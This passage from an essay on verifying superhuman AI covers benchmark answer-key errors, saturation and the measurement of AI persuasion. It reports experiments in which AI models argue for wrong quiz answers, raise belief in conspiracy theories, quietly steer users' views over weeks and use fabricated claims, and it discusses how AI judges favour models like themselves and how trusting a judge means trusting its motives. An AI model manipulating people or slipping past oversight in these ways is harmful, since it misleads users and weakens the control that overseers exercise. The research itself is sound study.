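These problems arose because checkers lacked time, good measurements or knowledge of the literature, and money can ease all three shortages. None arose because the AI was too advanced for its checkers. People could recognise each problem once somebody had looked in the right place.

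However, we would expect this pattern even if some AI work were already too advanced for its checkers to assess, because an error that no expert can recognise never becomes a known failure. Wentworth made the same objection about security flaws.

OpenAI's unintelligible manuscripts come closest to what the erosion argument predicts. A paper may baffle an expert because it is badly written, because it is wrong, or because the reasoning is beyond the expert, and the baffled expert can't tell which. Bad writing is probably the most common reason, given how many mathematicians complained about it.

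Somebody could test this using the manuscripts that have formal proofs, by inserting a serious error into half of the written versions and asking experts to identify that half without seeing the Lean code. If the experts did well, their verdicts on the other 419 manuscripts would deserve trust, and the remaining obstacle would be the 35 years of work. If they did no better than chance despite having plenty of time, step 4 of the erosion argument would already be true of these papers, and hiring more referees would not help.

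## Exams written and marked by experts

An expert may need a month to check one AI-written proof. Exams take much less work to run because the experts do their part in advance. They write the questions and agree on an answer key, and a program then compares each system's answers with the key. People in the field call such an exam a benchmark.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the best-known expert-written exams, with 2,500 questions on subjects from mathematics to the humanities. The organisers, at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, collected questions from specialists and accepted only those that leading models of the time had failed. The answer key records judgments that experts made beforehand, though the mechanical marking makes it easy to mistake for ground truth.

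### What a wrong key does to the scores

Suppose an exam has 1,000 questions and the key is wrong on 100 of them. A perfect system scores 90%, because it loses a mark wherever the experts made a mistake. A system that is right 95% of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the questions, scores 95% of 90%, or 85.5%, assuming its wrong answers never match the key's. A system that repeats all the experts' mistakes is right on only 900 questions, but it scores 100%.

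Errors in the answer key hardly matter for weak systems. Two systems that are right on 30% and 40% of the questions would score 27% and 36%, which is still the correct order. But a system can score above 90% on this exam only by making some of the same mistakes as the experts. It could do that if it had seen the key in training or learned from the same mistaken textbooks.

Manheim's cancer-detecting system would have this problem. Suppose a set of 1,000 scans includes 100 cancers that radiologists can see and ten that they can't. If the radiologists' labels are the answer key, a system that finds all 110 cancers scores 99%, and one that finds only the cancers radiologists can see scores 100%. The ten extra cancers count as false alarms, so a developer who trained the system to score higher would teach it to stop reporting them.

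### Audits of two answer keys

Some real answer keys are wrong on more than 10% of questions. In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for research, compared the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam with the published literature and judged about 29% of them wrong or misleading. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that experts spent only a few minutes on each question and that nobody required a full accuracy check. Scale AI then ran its own check and put the error rate at 18%.

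In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists judged each question and its answer, several AI models attempted the question repeatedly, and experts at the Chinese company Alibaba made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143 and could not settle the other 689.

Some of the corrections changed only the written explanation of an answer, which isn't scored. On the questions where Zhai and colleagues changed the wording or the answer, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 14% to 52%. Over the whole exam, it rose from 33% to 43%. A 38-point gain on about a quarter of the questions would produce that ten-point overall gain, so roughly a quarter of the questions probably had a fault that could lower a system's score.

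Such an audit also takes judgment. One question concerned a technique in which one AI model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The task was to say how often the second model would accept a piece if the two models were identical. The original answer was slightly less than always, because different routines on the hardware round numbers differently. Zhai and colleagues changed it to always, which is correct in theory, though an engineer might prefer the original.

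The auditors also saw the models' answers and may have leaned towards them when unsure. Alibaba makes some of the models it tested, but its competitors' models gained about as much from the corrections.

FrontierMath, a mathematics exam from the research group Epoch AI, seemed more reliable. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted its 350 problems, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours. According to systems-analysis.ru, a wiki, human reviewers who rechecked 35 problems early on found wrong answers to two, or about 6%. In May 2026, however, a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original exam.

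Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between 6% and 42%. The later count may include faulty questions as well as wrong answers, but the AI reviewers probably also noticed errors that people had missed. The June issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all the models' scores rose and that their ranking stayed similar. Scores under the old key were therefore too low, but they still ranked the models fairly accurately. On the corrected exam, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on the main set and 88% on the hardest problems.

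Hard exams contain errors partly because of how organisers select the questions. Suppose experts write 1,000 questions and get 50 of the answers wrong, and the organisers keep only the questions that current models fail. If models can solve 80% of the 950 sound questions, 190 of those remain along with all 50 faulty ones, and the error rate rises from 5% to 21%. If models can solve 95%, only about 48 sound questions remain, and more than half the exam is faulty. The exam will therefore get worse as models improve, even if the experts are just as careful as before.

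Question writers can catch some of these errors by looking at the models' answers. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a workshop where contributors could keep a question if at most three of five models answered it correctly. Many contributors revised their questions, and sometimes their own answers, after reading the models' replies, even when the question had already qualified. The authors also rechecked every question that no model had solved.

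### Physics problems where the experts were wrong

In February 2025, AI systems still failed most research-level problems in theoretical physics, according to *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025). Twenty months later, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues tested AI agents on 50 unpublished problems from specialists in many branches of the field (*TheoPhysEval*, 2026).

Many of the problems adapt a recent calculation to a new case. For example, one is based on a published analysis of a kind of black hole in five dimensions, and the solver must calculate a quantity in four dimensions. An expert who had published the original analysis needed about a day to work out the answer, and other experts would have needed several. Most of the answers are numbers that nobody could plausibly guess.

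OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems at an average cost of less than $3 each, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. Astra at first seemed to have failed several more. When Chandra and colleagues consulted the specialists who had supplied those problems, the specialists found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answer was right each time. The one problem it failed was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. No other model solved it either, and Chandra and colleagues concede that the intended solution involves some play on the wording.

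Step 4 of the erosion argument is that experts cannot tell a superhuman answer from a wrong one. These experts could tell them apart by redoing their own calculations after a disagreement. Looking again would not help the radiologists in Manheim's example, because they would still see no cancer on the scan.

The marking was more likely to catch errors that hurt Astra than errors that helped it. If Astra and a specialist had made the same mistake, their answers would have matched and nobody would have had a reason to recheck them. Independent solvers would rarely arrive at the same wrong number, but some of the specialists had used AI tools to solve their own problems, so their mistakes may not have been independent of Astra's.

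The result is a strong lower bound on Astra's ability to do well-defined calculations. Chandra and colleagues suggest that some models may already surpass the best human researchers at such calculations. They doubt that anyone has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of the exam, which would mean that no physicist could sit the whole exam for comparison. They add that researchers also need to choose questions worth asking and turn them into calculations, which the exam doesn't test.

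### Answers that physicians could not improve

Few medical questions can be answered with a single number, so for HealthBench (2025), OpenAI had 262 physicians help write marking criteria for 5,000 health conversations. A criterion might be that the answer tells the patient to seek emergency care. An AI judge then marked each answer against the criteria.

OpenAI also asked physicians to write their own answers, sometimes starting from models' answers. The physicians improved on answers from models available in September 2024, but they did not raise the scores of answers from April 2025 models.

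One explanation is that the newer answers were already as good as a physician could make them. Another is that the criteria could not measure the improvements. Physicians wrote the criteria, so an answer gets no credit for a good idea they did not think of, and it may lose marks for a treatment they wrongly consider harmful. It is impossible to tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

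### Saturation

Astra left only one problem on TheoPhysEval unsolved, so no later system can do noticeably better. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examines how common this is among 60 text-only benchmarks, chosen mainly from developers' reports and widely cited papers. It calls a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are near the maximum and too similar to tell the models apart.

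To calculate a benchmark's saturation index, Akhtar and colleagues divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the uncertainty expected from a test of that size. If the result is R, the index is exp(−R²), which is 1 when the top five models tie and falls towards 0 as the gap widens. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the researchers count as high or very high, and 14 of these reached 0.9.

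The count of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate uncertainty. They replace the number of questions in the usual formula with its square root, to stop a few enormous tests from dominating. Suppose the top model scores 92% on a 2,500-question exam and the fifth scores 90%. Akhtar and colleagues would treat the exam as if it had 50 questions and give it an index of 0.88. If they counted all 2,500 questions, the difference would be statistically significant and the index would be about 0.002.

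Under the usual formula, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18% stayed in the same one of the five saturation bands. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation is therefore more reliable than the finding that nearly half are saturated.

Larger benchmarks were less saturated, as were expert-curated ones when compared with others of a similar age. Keeping questions private made no visible difference, though only four of the 60 benchmarks did so. The index treats the highest score so far as the ceiling, so it cannot show whether the top models have mastered a task or have reached the highest score a faulty answer key allows.

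Replacing a saturated exam gets harder each time. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) argues that as models improve, only the hardest questions still distinguish between them, and few experts can write those. The rising cost of replacement is an assumption in the paper's economic model, but the errors in FrontierMath make it plausible.

### Using disagreement between people

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) describes a way to show that a system outperforms the people who label its test cases, without knowing any of the right answers. The method relies on how often these annotators disagree with one another.

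Suppose two annotators are right with probabilities a and b. Whenever both are right, they agree, so they agree at least as often as both are right. Some cases are easier than others, so an annotator is usually more likely to be right on a case that a colleague got right. The chance that both are right is then at least a × b, which gives

agreement ≥ P(both right) ≥ a × b

If two annotators are equally accurate, their accuracy is at most the square root of their agreement rate. For example, if they agree on 81% of cases, each can be right on at most 90% of them.

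For a larger group, Xu and colleagues average agreement over every pair of annotators, including each annotator paired with themselves, which counts as perfect agreement. The square of the group's average accuracy equals the average product of the two accuracies in each pair, so the average accuracy cannot exceed the square root of the average agreement.

Xu and colleagues then get a lower bound on the system's accuracy by comparing its labels with the annotators' majority vote. They assume that when the majority is wrong, the system gives the true label at least as often as it repeats the majority's mistake. Since the system is right whenever it agrees with a correct majority, this assumption means it is right at least as often as it agrees with the majority overall. If it agrees on 93% of cases, and the annotators are right on at most 90% on average, the system is more accurate than the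 average annotator.

They applied this to 10,000 pairs of sentences. Five annotators had judged whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The upper bound on their average accuracy was 90.4%. Leaving out each annotator's agreement with themselves gave 87.9%, which is probably closer to the truth but not guaranteed with only a few annotators. The language model SemBERT agreed with the consensus on 91.9% of the pairs.

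Xu and colleagues used the 87.9% figure to calculate 99.99% confidence that SemBERT beat the average annotator. The same calculation with the guaranteed bound gives about 70%.

Beating the average annotator is also a much lower standard than beating the best experts. And Xu and colleagues' method can detect only mistakes that vary from person to person, so it would fail on Manheim's scans. If every radiologist misses the same ten cancers, they agree on all 1,000 scans, the upper bound on their accuracy is 100%, and no system can exceed it.

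A system trained to imitate its annotators could also break the assumption about the majority's mistakes by repeating them. Xu and colleagues recommend testing their assumptions on a few cases with known answers. They did this with two sets of 100 images, asking people to pick the most common colour in one set and the most common shape in the other, and the assumptions held.

### Problems that nobody has solved

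Examiners can avoid a faulty answer key by setting problems with no known answer, as Epoch AI does with its collection of unsolved mathematical problems. Each model gets four attempts at each problem, and a solution that passes the automatic check counts toward the main tally once a mathematician has confirmed it (Epoch AI, *About FrontierMath*, 2026).

A system that solves an open problem has done something no person is known to have done, so an exam made of such problems has no ceiling at the human level. This kind of exam is less useful for comparing systems, because most of them may solve nothing. Each problem also works only once, since later systems can read the published solution.

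### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI also merges many exams into a single scale, much as chess ratings merge many games. The Epoch AI overview of this index lists 41 component benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. If C equals D, the model should score 50%. The benchmarks correspond to opponents in the Elo system. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores.

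With enough overlapping results, the index can compare models that no single benchmark could. In data from Epoch AI, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 1% on a harder mock mathematics competition. GPT-5 scored 87% on the mock competition and 25% on FrontierMath. GSM8K is too easy to measure GPT-5 and FrontierMath is too hard to measure GPT-4, but the mock competition links the two models because both have scores on it. The index places GPT-4 at about 126 and GPT-5 at 150.

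Mistakes in the answer keys carry over into the index. GPT-5's 25%, for example, came from the original FrontierMath, before Epoch corrected it. Suppose a benchmark has an α of 0.2 and a key that is 10% wrong. A perfect system scores 90%, and from that score the formula places it 11 points above the benchmark's difficulty, however much more capable it is. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that errors can hold scores below 100%, but their basic formula does not account for this.

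Epoch AI says the index's absolute values are meaningless by themselves. It fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and there is no maximum. A model that scored 170 would be as far ahead of GPT-5 as GPT-5 was ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on benchmarks hard enough to separate them. The calculation doesn't include human performance, so its score would not show how the model compares with the best experts.

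People can relate index scores to human performance afterwards. When Epoch launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, which is based on how long skilled people take to complete tasks. At that rate, a model scoring 170 could handle tasks 16 times as long as GPT-5 could. But METR was already running short of hard enough tasks, so nobody knows whether the relationship still holds at that level.

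A single number also doesn't show how a model's performance varies between tasks. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one involving images. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field. Someone who wants to know whether a system can design a pathogen would learn little from its index score.

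The index also needs a steady supply of harder tests. The July issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Epoch had begun tracking 22 more benchmarks in about a month, and that seven of the latest feed into the index. Epoch had also built a test in which models play a complex board game repeatedly, to see whether they learn from experience.

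## Experiments that measure persuasion

An examiner can measure how persuasive an AI system is without having an answer key or being persuasive themselves. The examiner asks people what they believe, has them talk to the system, and then asks again. If their answers change more than those of people who didn't talk to it, the system persuaded them, regardless of what an expert would think of its arguments.

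Experiments can measure persuasion even when participants are poor judges of what they are told. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) checked the claims that human and AI persuaders made in thousands of conversations. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. The researchers could still record how participants' views changed.

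So the erosion argument fails for persuasion at step 2, which requires a human expert as the judge. But persuasive AI strengthens the argument elsewhere. In the same conversations, false claims were associated with about as much opinion change as true ones. A system that can persuade the public with false claims might also persuade an expert who grades its work by opinion, although experts are presumably harder to fool on their own subject.

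### The standard experiment

In the 2026 study, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 (strong disagreement) to 100. A computer then randomly paired each participant with an AI persuader, a human persuader or, in the control group, a chatbot that discussed a non-political topic. The pair exchanged typed messages, typically for 14 minutes, and the participant rated the proposal again. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human.

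Random assignment makes the groups alike, apart from chance differences, in everything except the conversation. People may soften an opinion merely because someone has asked them to think about it, so the experiment includes a control group. Suppose the average rating rises from 50 to 63 after a talk with the AI and from 50 to 51 after a control chat. The AI's effect is then 13 minus 1, or 12 points.

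Many studies also question people again weeks or months later. This shows whether the change lasted and helps rule out politeness, since someone who only wanted to please the researchers has little reason to repeat the answer ten months later.

### AI against human persuaders

In early experiments, language models were about as persuasive as people. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 25,982 Americans gave their opinion on a policy, most of them after reading one short message written by a person or one of 24 language models. A model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points. No model was significantly more persuasive than the human-written messages.

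Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person. GPT-4 was about as persuasive as the human opponents. When it knew the participant's age, politics and other personal details, the odds that the participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent were 81% higher than in ordinary debates between people.

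The human persuaders in these studies had little reason to try hard. Liu, Salvi and colleagues paid theirs for results in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025). Of their 1,242 participants, 888 took a quiz, most while chatting with a persuader who argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. Quiz takers chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.9% of the time when it was a paid human. Claude led by about 13 percentage points on the first question, but its lead shrank by about a point with each further question. Quiz takers seem to have become warier after catching Claude arguing for an answer they knew to be wrong.

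The 2026 study, which covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants, set a much higher standard for the human persuaders. Its debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuaders | Change in opinion compared with the control group |
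|---|---|
| 132 randomly recruited people | 4.7 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI models | about 13 points |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They still trailed it by 4.1 points.

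AI was also more persuasive than humans when money was at stake. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. The canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence.

Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. AI is therefore superhuman at changing strangers' opinions in a text chat if judged by results, but about as good as a coached champion at similar length and pace. The same question about what counts as superhuman applies to the StarCraft and Dota systems.

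Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a statistically undetectable 0.4.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from typed messages, though researchers have begun to test speech. Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a Russian news report, describes an experiment in which an AI phoned about 4,300 Americans to argue about politics. Male and female voices were about equally persuasive.

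### Conspiracy theories and a flagged dataset

Political opinions on unfamiliar policies may be easy to change, but conspiracy theories are a harder test because believers have a reputation for resisting evidence. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 believers discuss their theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which gave evidence against it. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later.

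In 2026 the journal Science, which had published the paper, attached an expression of concern to it. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the paper and its published analysis code applied different rules for screening participants, and a coding error had added spliced rows to the public data. The researchers gave Science a corrected analysis and reported that its results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. Science was still evaluating the corrected analysis when the notice appeared.

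An independent repeat of the experiment is better evidence than a reanalysis by the original team. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* quotes the political scientist Brendan Nyhan as saying that he and his students reproduced the result in two experiments at Dartmouth College. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, extended the result to another set of theories, but all three of the original researchers were on that team. Because several experiments support the basic finding, it looks sound to me, even if some published figures change.

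For *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and told AI models to argue for or against it. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. Later corrections reversed the increase, which made the experiment ethically defensible.

### Four ceilings

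Someone who starts at 60 on a 100-point scale can move up by at most 40 points, and someone who starts at 95 by at most five. For one experiment in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) picked issues with moderate initial support to avoid this ceiling. The ceiling may still have affected the 2026 results. The AI beat human persuaders by 8.7 points among people who were initially fairly sceptical of a proposal, but by only 3.7 points among people who already leaned towards it.

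A ceiling can also distort comparisons. In the quiz experiment, Claude persuaded quiz takers more often than the paid humans did, by 10.3 percentage points when arguing for wrong answers and by 3.5 when arguing for right ones. The roughly threefold difference between these leads is a misleading measure of how much better Claude is at deceiving people than at informing them, because quiz takers already followed the humans to the right answer 85.1% of the time, which left only 14.9 points to gain. As a share of the possible gain, Claude's lead was larger for right answers (23%) than for wrong ones (16%).

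On average, though, the opinion scale could still register a far stronger persuader. The most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training in the *Levers* study had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

Comparing a system with people has a different weakness, because it only ranks the system against whoever took part. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), every model was more persuasive on immigration than the human comparison, but that comparison was a video of 30 to 60 seconds, while the chatbots typically wrote 614 words over a conversation.

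Even the strong comparison of 2026 does not rule out that some people are more persuasive than the AI. It produced 318 estimates for 275 persuaders, some of them measured twice, and none was higher than the AI's. If those 275 had been a random sample of the world's salespeople, we could be 95% confident that no more than about 1.1% of salespeople would beat the AI. In a profession of a million, that could still be up to 11,000 people. Hackenburg and colleagues note that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested, and so might a friend or doctor whom the listener already trusts.

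Examiners can also compare two AI systems directly, as they do with chess engines, but small differences again need enormous samples. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of people needed in each group is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (SD / difference)²

where SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual ratings vary. If it is 25 points, a 5-point difference takes about 390 people per group, and a 1-point difference takes 9,800. Asking for opinions beforehand helps. If the first rating accounts for 64% of the variation in the second, the 9,800 falls to about 3,500.

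The debate experiment had only 150 people in each of its AI groups. Salvi and colleagues originally reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with personal details than without them. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* (September 2026) because they had miscalculated the p-value, which was 0.07 instead of 0.04. They suggest the groups were probably too small. The *Levers* study, with 76,977 participants, found a benefit from personalisation of only 0.43 points. By the formula above, a simple two-group experiment would need about 53,000 people per group to detect it.

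Studies also disagree about whether conversation makes AI more persuasive. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In the larger *Levers* study, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model.

More money would allow larger samples, but researchers still could not ethically test the most dangerous kinds of persuasion, such as talking volunteers into giving away their savings, joining a violent movement or betraying an employer. They use policy opinions, quiz answers and a £1 bonus instead. Success at these may be a poor guide to success at the dangerous kinds, because earlier work cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated.

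### What a flat result means

If a new model persuades no better than the last one, the limit could lie in the AI, in people or in the test. A limit on how far people can be persuaded would also apply to future systems, while a limit in one AI system might disappear with the next release.

The single-message experiment produced a nearly flat curve. Its best-fitting formula implied that a model with 100 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as the largest models tested, whose size the researchers assumed, would add only 1.25 points. An earlier version, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), estimated a ceiling of roughly 12 points but warned that it could be higher for models trained to persuade.

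Much of that ceiling came from how the models were tested. In the *Levers* study the models held conversations, and better elicitation made a large difference. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but with different later training, differed by 3.5 points. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, rose from about 6 points to 9 when a second model chose the most promising of at least 12 draft replies at each turn. The two studies used different countries and issues, so the comparison is rough, but 15.9 points is well above the supposed ceiling.

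A system may also get a result near zero because it is unwilling to persuade people. GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories in the experiment by Costello and colleagues, so its refusals do not show how persuasive it could be.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment that randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that, for eight weeks, quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved their attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation, which moved their attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, more than ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

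The open conversation had a large effect, so it is unlikely that these people could not be persuaded or that AI could not persuade them. Perhaps the policy seldom came up, or hints dropped into other conversations do little to persuade. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users to sit through an argument. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise sees no evidence that the superhuman results in studies have carried over to the real world. Both points concern AI's influence in practice, and the experiments still give a strong lower bound on how persuasive AI can be when people listen.

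The audience can also change. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI wrote all the replies but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less, because they saw little point in trying to change its mind, and it persuaded them more. If people started arguing more with chatbots, the same system would score lower without having lost any ability.

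Showing that people, rather than the AI systems, limit persuasion would require several differently built systems, each thoroughly elicited, to level off at the same point well short of the end of the scale. Longer conversations and new kinds of argument would also have to make no difference. The *Levers* study mentions theories that imply such a psychological limit, but persuasion in its experiments was still rising with model size and better training.

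### Persuasion in developers' safety frameworks

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and autonomous action by models. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list in April 2025, 14 months before the evidence that AI can beat champion debaters appeared. It said it would instead deal with the risk through its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. Under that version, no persuasion score could trigger the framework's stronger safeguards.

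Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The addition set a risk threshold for models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially and systematically in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm.

*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which gets around their reasoning by deceiving them. A change in someone's rating looks the same either way, so examiners have to check the persuader's claims to tell the two apart. In the most persuasive conditions of the *Levers* study, 29.7% of the AI's claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average. But when the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, its accuracy fell and its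 persuasiveness did not significantly change.

Google DeepMind's threshold concerns high-stakes situations, which researchers cannot ethically recreate. A developer can show with harmless experiments that its model is highly persuasive, but to show that the model falls below the threshold, the developer has to extrapolate from experiments on policy opinions and gifts of less than £1.

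## AI systems as examiners

Some of the tests described so far already use AI judges. OpenAI uses one to mark the answers in HealthBench, and Epoch AI used AI reviewers to look for errors in FrontierMath. People can still check a sample of that marking.

Evaluators could not check an AI judge's marks against those of human experts if the work were beyond every human expert. The marks are only as reliable as the judge, and the claim that the judge can mark such work reliably is itself a capability claim that somebody has to verify. Using a second AI to verify it raises the same question about the second AI.

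Murty, Paradise and Sharma (2023), in *Pseudointelligence*, argue that a claim about a model's capability is meaningful only relative to a stated evaluator, and that self-evaluation cannot support the claim if the evaluator is derived directly from the model. In the extreme case, a judge that accepts any answer matching its own would mark all its own answers correct, no matter how many were wrong.

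People can test an AI judge on questions with known answers, but they then have to assume that its accuracy carries over to questions no human can answer. They also have to assume that the judge reports honestly, which is a claim about its motives. When people rely on an AI's word to verify a capability, they therefore also face the difficulty of verifying that AI's motives.

### Why more judges may not help

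One obvious remedy is to ask several judges. Suppose two judges each err on 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, both err on 1% of cases. If each judge errs with probability p and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the figure is

P(both wrong) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If two judges each err with probability p = 0.1 and their errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the probability that both are wrong is p² + ρp(1 − p) = 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5%. When one judge is wrong, the other is therefore wrong 55% of the time, compared with 10% if their errors were independent.

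AI judges can make many of the same mistakes even when they come from different companies. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two responses on a test with trusted labels. The models were 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. A majority vote was 93.3% accurate, barely better than the average judge.

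Hossain and colleagues convert the correlation into an effective number of independent judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). For these three judges, it is 1.4. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 1/0.56, or 1.8.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, also found that nine models from seven families were equivalent to only about 2.2 independent judges. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine equally accurate judges who erred independently would have been right 99.99% of the time. The whole panel scored 72.0%, and its best member alone scored 71.8%.

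An answer counts as right here if it matches the majority of 100 human annotators, so some of the shared errors may be the annotators' mistakes. But in about half of the wrong answers on questions that all nine models missed, the models marked a contradiction where most annotators did not, which looks more like a bias the models share.

Polling one model repeatedly helps even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a small model's accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five.

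Mixing strong and weak judges adds independence. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to a panel of six leading ones, the effective number of judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. But the larger panel's majority vote was 91.5% accurate, below the 93.3% that the three best models achieved together, so an examiner cannot choose a panel on independence alone.

Errors that judges share can also make one system look better than another on too little evidence. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 pairs of responses, with votes from ten judges on each pair. In up to 28% of the samples, a test that counted all 1,000 votes as separate evidence found a significant difference, while a test that counted each pair once did not.

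### Judges favour models that make similar mistakes

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) tested whether AI judges are fair to models unlike themselves. Thirty-nine models answered thousands of questions, once as multiple choice and once in free text. The multiple-choice scores measured each model's accuracy. Nine AI judges then marked the free-text answers without seeing the answer key.

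To measure how similar two models are, Goel and colleagues compare how often they agree with how often they would agree by chance. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results would match on 82%. The two correlated judges in the example above would match on 91%. That is half of the way from 82% to 100%, so their similarity is 0.5. (The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes account of how confident the models are.)

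The more similar a model was to the judge, the higher the judge scored it, with an average correlation of 0.84. This is partly because accurate models resemble accurate judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%.

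This bias is a particular problem when the system being tested has surpassed its judge. The judge would mark the system down where the system is right and the judge is wrong, much as happened to Manheim's cancer-detecting system, and would give higher marks to a system that shared the judge's misconceptions.

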